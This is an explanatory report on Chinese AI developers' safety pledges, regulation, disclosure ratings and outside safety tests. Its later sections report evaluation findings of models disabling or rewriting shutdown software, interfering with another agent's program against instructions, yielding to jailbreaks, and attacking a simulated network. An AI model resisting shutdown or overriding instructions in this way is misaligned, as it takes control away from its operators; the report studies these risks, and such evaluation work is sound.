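# Chinese AI Companies' Safety Disclosures and the Dispute over China's Commitment to AI Safety

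## What China's companies and government have promised, and why disclosure matters

Chinese companies build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, but publish little about the models' dangers. Three of these companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the Beijing developer of the GLM models, called Zhipu or Zhipu AI in older sources), have signed a public pledge to test their models before release and tell the public about risks. Critics see the limited disclosure as a sign that the pledge means little. Others reply that a company can stay silent for many reasons, and that China's government and research institutes have begun to take severe AI risks seriously.

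The argument is about safety disclosure, which is anything a developer publishes about a model's risks, how it tested for them and what it did about them. Much of this appears in system cards (or model cards), which developers release with a model to report its test results, including safety tests. A safety framework is a developer's published general policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and who decides. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some developers also look for early signs of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

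Testing before release matters especially in China because so many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, as the International AI Safety Report of 2026 warned in a passage that China Daily quoted, whereas the developer of a closed model can still repair a fault after launch. Users can also more easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Outsiders can run their own tests on a downloaded model, but those tests won't show what the developer checked before release, or which problems it found and left in place.

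"China's commitment to AI safety" can mean state policy, the work of research bodies or the conduct of companies, and people often cite evidence of one as proof of another. The government has made fairly strong statements. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected threat, in January 2025. It also reports that a month later the government listed AI safety among the risks to monitor in its revised emergency response plan. In July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai (ChinaAET, 2026). Chinese officials are calmer about AI than some people in the American debate. They largely see it as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China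 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research body, has published its own risk framework and test results. It also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. CnAISDA, formed in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities and several state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job is to represent China abroad. Some members evaluate models, but the association itself does no substantial testing and cannot impose requirements on developers. A good framework from Shanghai AI Lab therefore does not show what DeepSeek does before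 a release.

### What the companies signed

The first pledge that a Chinese company joined was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary public pledge that no law enforces. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to it. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MLex (2025) reported that the British government added the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on 7 February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, checked late that year.

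Signatories of the Seoul text promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They also promise to define the point at which such a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below that point. They must be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where it would reveal sensitive commercial information, an exemption noted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Outsiders can still check whether a company has kept the central promise by looking for a published framework.

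The Chinese pledge followed in December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance's secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Signatories promise to appoint a leader responsible for safety, have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses before release, secure their data and infrastructure, and do research on frontier safety. They also promise to disclose their safety governance measures, describe a model's capabilities and limitations, and inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others".

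This is a low bar, since a company could arguably inform the public of risks with a paragraph in its terms of service. The pledge does not require signatories to publish test results or a safety framework, and it sets no threshold at which they would hold a model back. It lists industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as priority areas for testing, but does not mention help with weapons or cyberattacks. Singer found the wording close enough to the Seoul text to suggest direct inspiration. He thought the pledge might lack red lines because the government wanted AI to lift the economy and did not want to look heavy-handed. As a reason to take the pledge seriously, he noted that recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

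In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, 2025), which is slightly broader than the December text. The promise on openness is unchanged. The framework adds a promise on international cooperation and expands the one on frontier research to include assessing and preventing misuse "in high-risk scenarios". It does not define those scenarios, and it removes the earlier mention of AI agents and robots, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted. It also removes a phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in such systems, which was the closest the December text came to addressing loss of control.

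Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part in this second round. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers, called the company conspicuously absent. But the members of CnAISDA issued the July text, and it carries no company signatures. On CAICT's website for the commitments, Concordia AI found five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17, which include DeepSeek. CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, still gave the total as 22 in January 2026. DeepSeek therefore probably remained bound by its December promise, and companies probably did not have to sign the July text separately. DeepSeek's supposed absence is weak evidence of a retreat. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is a clearer case of absence because it is not among the 22 signatories.

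### Law and state guidance

Chinese developers also face binding rules. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China, it must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. CAICT describes algorithm filing, security assessment and enforcement campaigns as the core of the Chinese system. By the end of August 2025, 538 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a report on the use of generative AI in China. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the method for the assessment, including basic security requirements for training data, the model and its answers.

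The filing requirement has real force, because a company that ignores it risks losing its home market. But the company submits its assessment to the regulator, and the public learns little more than that the service has filed. The standard also deals mainly with unlawful content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, so a model could do very well on all of these and still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

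The authorities have continued to write binding rules where they see a pressing harm. Five agencies issued measures on humanlike AI services, such as companion chatbots, which took effect on 15 July 2026. As of mid-2026, no binding national rule covered severe risks from frontier models. The authorities had started work that July on a safety benchmark for large models, covering risks such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). By November, officials were preparing legislation and safety standards covering development through deployment, but the reports gathered in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gave no timetable.

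For now, companies have guidance in the form of the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee directed by the cyberspace regulator published version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Version 2.0 is a technical document without the force of law. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

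### What silence can mean

Critics argue that a developer that takes severe risks seriously will test for them before release and then publish at least a summary, because outsiders can then check the work and a summary costs very little compared with training a model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish little of this kind, so the critics conclude that these companies have probably tested little and that their signatures should not reassure anyone.

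It is doubtful whether a developer that tests for severe risks will publish the results, and this affects how strongly silence suggests that it didn't test. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all developers test and the rest have nothing to publish. If 80 percent of the testers publish their results, a silent developer has about a 17 percent chance of having tested. If only 20 percent publish, the chance is 44 percent, close to the initial 50 percent. Silence from a Chinese developer is therefore strong evidence that it didn't test only if Chinese developers that test usually publish their results.

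A company might keep its test results private. They can reveal a lot about a model to competitors, which is why the Seoul signatories wanted their commercial exemption. Some material also appears to be unpublished. After the December 2024 pledge, CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, Concordia AI reported. In July, 18 companies disclosed practices through CAICT's website, but Concordia AI found the published summaries "relatively generic". CAICT's request does not show that every company had a useful evaluation dataset, let alone one on biological weapons.

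A company might also consider the state the proper audience for its safety disclosures. It has already satisfied the regulator in order to launch, and it may see no reason to satisfy foreign readers as well. This fits the Chinese system, but it explains silence only about the risks that the regulator's assessment covers, and that assessment was not designed around dangerous capabilities. The signatories of the December pledge also accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" and described such promises as key to earning the trust of the global community, so people outside the regulator's office can fairly ask what to base that trust on.

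Some developers may lack the people and methods for safety work. The CAICT report calls the means of identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate, and it describes safety teams that sit inside one business unit of a large group and struggle to influence the rest. This explanation is plausible for a start-up but harder to accept for Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which has no published safety framework either.

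No Chinese rule requires developers to publish a safety framework, whereas California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in late 2025 and the European Union has its own requirements. American companies published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so legal differences explain part of the contrast with China. They do not explain all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before those state laws passed, and CAICT held up both as examples when it asked Chinese companies for their own methods in early 2025.

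These explanations can all be true of the same company, but they have different implications. If a developer does no safety testing, its models should have weak safeguards in every area. If it tests mainly to satisfy the regulator, its safeguards should work much better on content that Chinese law forbids than on weapons or hacking. If it discloses little mainly because no law requires disclosure, it should disclose more once a law requires it to.

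The Future of Life Institute leans furthest towards the critics. In its 2026 index, it gave DeepSeek an F and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and said that deferring to government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity". It also criticised Western companies, finding that reassuring public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match what the companies did. Concordia AI is more hopeful. It saw CAICT's follow-up with the signatories as a sign of serious intent, though it acknowledged that nothing binds them. It also helped write the Shanghai AI Lab framework, so it has a stake in the field it reports on.

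Singer, Elmgren and Guest take a position between these two in their AI Frontiers article. They consider the Chinese evaluation work a significant step and the concern of the scientists behind CnAISDA genuine. They also judge that Chinese policy puts frontier safety second to growth, that the field remains far less mature in China than in the United States, and that no Chinese signatory had yet fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They propose watching whether the developers fulfill the commitments they signed.

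## Ratings and counts of what the companies publish

DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge in December 2024 and released R1 a month later. R1 is an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Much of the criticism of Chinese companies' safety disclosures stems from this release, because the accompanying paper contained almost nothing about safety.

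### DeepSeek R1 before and after peer review

In the January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain how they trained the model and give its scores on many tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. They mention in passing that they trained it partly for "harmlessness" and that it refused some questions after safety training. They report no safety test, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's safety work succeeded.

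Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper on 17 September 2025. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the reviewers' comments, and described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called the publication a significant shift toward transparency.

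The new material is a proper safety report. For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined them with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to bypass a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged unsafe.

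| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service. It compares each question with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, which checks them against 11 written standards and can have the answer withdrawn. People who download R1 don't get the filter, so the relevant figure for them is 85.9 percent. DeepSeek advised them to build something similar. The company deserves some credit for publishing such a bad result about its own product.

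*DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's safety more favourably than its figures support. It attributes the weakness of open models under attack to the missing filter, but Qwen2.5 is also open and did about as well as GPT-4o. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. With the filter, 6.6 percent of R1's answers to those questions were unsafe, and without it 28.9 percent were, the worst result of any model in the comparison.

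The larger gap concerns severe risks. DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave an unsafe answer, a test that counts a useless recipe for a weapon the same as a workable one. It also had reason to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, since it warned in the same paper that R1's reasoning could make a plan for manufacturing explosives more practical. But it reported no measurement of that effect and no test for loss of control. The 11 standards forbid help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. They also require answers to follow local policies and laws and forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions, so DeepSeek built one filter for both dangerous content and content that Chinese law restricts.

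In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a critic on Springer Nature's community site called DeepSeek's safety evaluation very thorough but objected that it was entirely static. DeepSeek tested jailbreaks from a fixed collection, whereas a determined attacker changes the wording until something works. The real failure rate under attack could therefore be higher, including for the filtered service.

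It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek knew at launch. It took some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the model's release, so at least part of the report was written after the release. The in-house questions may be older. R1 is useful for judging other companies' silence because DeepSeek had done some safety work that its first paper barely described, and it published detailed results when reviewers pressed for them. As far as either version shows, DeepSeek had not tested for the most severe risks.

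### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies on a much wider range of evidence than one paper. Its AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment, on the tests that a company runs or allows others to run
- Current Harms, on how its models score in safety benchmarks and what harm they have done
- Safety Frameworks
- Existential Safety, on plans for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities
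- Governance and Accountability, which includes protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing

For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the domains closest to their own fields. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

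| Edition | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | F (0.62) | not graded | F (0.37) |
| December 2025 | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) |
| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |

Anthropic scored highest in July 2026 with only 2.66, a C+. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65 and the French company Mistral scored 0.33, both failing grades.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In December 2025 DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D-, though their scores differed by only 0.04 points. Larger changes are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 in the edition after the Nature paper, but Z.ai's rose by 0.50 over the same months, so the paper probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's gain. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek issued a safety policy in December 2026, too late to affect any of these grades.

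The Future of Life Institute, a Western organization, tried to avoid marking Chinese companies down for following a different system. It gave its experts a short account of Chinese law, standards and policy guidance for each relevant domain, alongside the corresponding European and American rules. The experts seem to have used this account, and China's rules appear to have raised the companies' ratings somewhat. In its advice to all three Chinese companies, the institute wrote that their ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. Because the assessments that companies file with the regulator are not public, the experts could give credit only for the regulatory duty, not for how well a company had carried it out.

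Some of the indicators still favour Western companies. Half of the ten indicators for Information Sharing concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to a G7 scheme, signing the European Union's code of practice, keeping the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and the indicators do not include the December 2024 pledge. This probably affects the totals only modestly, because Information Sharing is one of six domains and the Chinese companies scored even lower in Risk Assessment. Under Safety Frameworks, companies did get some credit for signing pledges, although one expert dismissed such commitments as generic.

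For that domain the institute borrowed its indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that analyses and ranks companies' published safety frameworks. SaferAI assesses them under four headings:

- risk identification: whether the company looks for risks systematically, for instance by having people attack the model and by working out how harm could come about
- risk analysis and evaluation: whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response
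- risk treatment: whether it has measures to contain the model, safeguard its deployment and monitor it over time
- risk governance: whether someone is clearly responsible, with independent oversight and open reporting

SaferAI's ranking covers only companies with a published framework, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had none in July 2026. A Chinese company's absence from a ranking of frameworks therefore shouldn't count as a further mark against it. SaferAI has also tested a Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, but that test was separate from the ranking. SaferAI's ranking and the index are not fully independent, because SaferAI gave the institute both indicators and the underlying evidence, although the institute's own experts gave the grades.

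### How far the grades repeat the silence

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it can't check individual claims. If a Chinese company runs good tests but publishes nothing about them, the experts have nothing to grade, and it may get the same F as a company that runs no tests.

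Averaging the domains makes the problem worse. Current Harms depends least on what a company publishes, because outsiders can run benchmarks on its models and journalists can report incidents, but it counts for only one-sixth of the overall score. A company with a perfect 4.0 in Current Harms and zeros elsewhere because it publishes nothing would score 0.67 overall, about the same as xAI's failing 0.65. A low grade is thus good evidence that a company discloses little, and citing it as separate proof of neglect partly counts the same lack of disclosure twice.

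The survey partly addresses this problem because companies could use it to describe tests they had never written up. Of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, only Z.ai answered, but the experts gave all three an F for Risk Assessment. Z.ai's F is somewhat stronger evidence of limited testing than the other two companies' grades, though Z.ai may have withheld information for commercial reasons because the institute publishes the answers.

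The companies rank differently in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F) and just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both C). The experts found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and praised it for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek got a D-, and its benchmark results, like Mistral's, were much worse than the other companies'.

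A C- in this domain would be surprising if Z.ai and Alibaba neglected safety altogether, but benchmarks determine only part of the grade. Meta lost marks over harm to children, including harm that led to a $375 million jury verdict against it, and xAI lost marks over reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Z.ai and Alibaba did better partly because the experts knew of fewer serious incidents involving their products. The benchmarks also mostly cover topics such as fairness, honesty and refusing harmful requests, so, like the Chinese filing standard, they provide little information about dangerous capabilities.

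### Counting releases

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted disclosures instead of relying on expert judgement. It looked at 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them (94.9 percent). Only 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a safety result tied to the specific model, and nine (1.1 percent) had one by the day of launch. By that standard, R1 has a safety result, but it was published after launch.

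The total of 857 probably makes the record look worse than it is, because developers release many minor models. DeepSeek released eight models with its January 2025 paper: R1, an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's output. If each counts as a release, a thorough report on R1 covers only one of the eight. Few people would expect a full set of severe-risk tests for every small variant, but some checks are reasonable because a variant can behave differently from the original.

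If, say, only 100 of the 857 releases were major new models and all 31 safety results belonged to them, the share with a result would rise from 3.6 to 31 percent, but the share with a result by launch would still be at most 9 percent. Minor releases can therefore explain much of the low overall share, but they can't easily explain why so few results were ready at launch, when they are most useful for an open-weight model.

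The count also begins about three years before Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. A count of major models released since December 2024 would be a fairer test of whether the signatories have done what they promised.

The figures also can't establish a gap between China and the United States. That would require counting American releases under the same rules, including the many small models and variants that American developers also release. The index's Risk Assessment grades, which concern each company's flagship models, are a rough substitute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while all three Chinese companies and Mistral got an F.

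### Weak practice outside China

Defenders of the Chinese companies can point out that poor safety practice is not unique to China. The Future of Life Institute also makes this point, noting that the three failing companies in July 2026 came from the United States, China and Europe. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

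This is a good reply to the view that thin disclosure shows a specifically Chinese indifference to safety. Mistral fits that view least. It had no published framework either, and it scored below DeepSeek despite being based in the European Union, where the law on AI safety is comparatively strict. Mistral's record is also a reason to be cautious about assuming that Chinese companies would disclose more if the law required it, although some of the European deadlines had not yet arrived when the institute graded Mistral.

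The reply is a weaker excuse for the lack of disclosure. xAI published a framework and still failed, so publication doesn't guarantee good conduct, but it does let outsiders notice when a company's conduct gets worse. The experts could criticise Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause because Anthropic had published both versions. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no comparable promise by July 2026, so outsiders would not have known if any of them had quietly relaxed an internal limit.

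## Tests of Chinese models by outside evaluators

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's internal limits, but they can test its models by downloading a copy or using the developer's online interface (API). Chinese and Western evaluators have done so since 2025, including for the severe risks that DeepSeek's R1 paper left out. Their results suggest that the leading Chinese models are less capable of serious harm than the best American ones, but also less well protected against misuse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

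### Shanghai AI Lab's framework and test rounds

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for judging how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. It breaks each risk into a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. For biological weapons, the environment might be a chatbot with filters, or a model that people run on their own machines. The threat source might be a user who wants to start an epidemic, and the enabling capability might be skill at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Harm comes from particular combinations of these, so the same model can be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another.

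The framework then sets two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome the framework treats as intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment. In the red zone, the developer should stop development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

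Shanghai AI Lab applied the method the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, six Alibaba models and several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and found that none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Zone |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
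| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The entry for biology and chemistry is the most important one for open-weight models. The lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it said a firmer answer would require more detailed work on how an attack might unfold. The framework calls for controlled deployment in that zone, but a developer has little control over a model that anyone can download. A company that followed the framework would therefore have had to settle the question before releasing a model's weights.

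DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no duty to do that, because the state-backed lab has no authority over them. The results also gave some cause for concern, since newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

In version 1.5 of the test report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested five of the seven areas in February 2026. They left out biological and chemical risks, so the open question about those risks remained. For cyber offence, they added 17 more complex scenarios. In separate hacking puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning. The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also found that if 1 to 5 percent of a model's additional training data was flawed, the model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects.

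The update also reports tests of remedies. One training method cut the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62 percent. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can pick up unsafe habits as they work, and reminders to act safely gave only superficial protection against this.

The three companies are hard to compare on this evidence because the two rounds cover different developers. The first included models from DeepSeek and Alibaba but none from Z.ai. The list for the update includes Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max but no DeepSeek model. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have also kept revising the framework, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites version 2.0 from July 2026.

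### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers from several countries and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a capability score for how well it performs tasks that could help cause harm, and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly. The Risk Index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score, so a model can become riskier on this measure even if its safeguards are as good as before.

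Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached so far rose by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. A single model can set this record and later models cannot lower it, so the increases show that the riskiest models became riskier, but not whether the typical model did.

Much of the increase came from models becoming more capable. The best score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. Safety did not keep pace with capability. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

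The differences between model families don't split neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The index of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology, while the sharp rise in loss of control was in the Grok models of xAI, an American company.

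The decline in the index for DeepSeek and Qwen is some evidence against the view that these companies neglect safety. The index can fall only if a model becomes safer or less capable of dangerous tasks. Since capabilities were generally growing, better safeguards are the more likely explanation.

Safeguards were poor across much of the industry. Concordia AI tested models against 31 kinds of jailbreak and scored each model's resistance out of 100. Only 40 percent of models scored above 80, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. In one test, 35 percent of models refused fewer than half of the harmful biological questions. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on safety and capability overall, but scored notably lower in biology. They can still pose more risk than closed models with the same scores because their safeguards are easier to remove.

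Two later reports had more mixed results. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. One explanation may be that Chinese developers work hardest on what the regulator checks, since refusing harmful requests is close to what the filing standard requires and staying under human control is not. But Concordia's monitoring also covers Western developers, which don't answer to that regulator for their home markets, so the finding only weakly supports this explanation.

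In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the May finding, since capability can grow faster than safeguards improve, but the increase is much larger than the 17 to 50 percent in the first report. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and if it introduced harder tests or a different scale, that may explain some of the increase.

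### British and American tests of Kimi K3

Government evaluators have looked more closely at hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

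Their main test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

The institutes also gave the models 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

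Kimi K3 was well behind the closed American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The scores do not compare how willingly the models help, because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have such safeguards switched on, so a would-be attacker might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

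The result is a limited guide to real attacks because the simulated network had no defenders, set no penalty for triggering an alarm and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the institutes to a few tests. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. That was a new level for an open-weight model. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Forkast reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters on schedule, four days after the institutes published their findings.

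### Two Chinese tests of DeepSeek

In autumn 2026 two Beijing groups published tests of DeepSeek's newer models. The first was Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of how an AI agent behaves when running on V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek had released on 17 October. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

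The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including scenarios that tempt an agent to blackmail someone. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

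The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model mostly put finishing the task first unless told otherwise, rather than resisting its operators at all costs. Fangcun AI read the result the same way, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This behavior is less alarming than a fixed aim of survival, but it is still a fault, because people who run agents will not always think to add the instruction, and in the memory test an explicit instruction did not help.

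DeepSeek commissioned the second test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biological tests and might make certain laboratory work easier for a non-expert. The August version was substantially safer than the April one but still clearly more willing than the other models to use persuasion on harmful topics.

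V4 Pro's safety depends heavily on whether the people who run it add guardrails. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails made it 18 to 47 points more robust and helped most in biology, much as DeepSeek's filter had helped R1. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, as Stan (2026) noted in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

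DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's report, but the fee was agreed in advance, whatever the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. A company would also be unlikely to pay for a made-up figure as unfavourable as 40 percent. A more serious concern is that much of the Chinese evidence comes from Concordia AI, which also helped write the Shanghai framework and runs the monitor. This makes Fangcun AI's test valuable. It had no funding from DeepSeek and found a similar rate of shutdown resistance in a different model.

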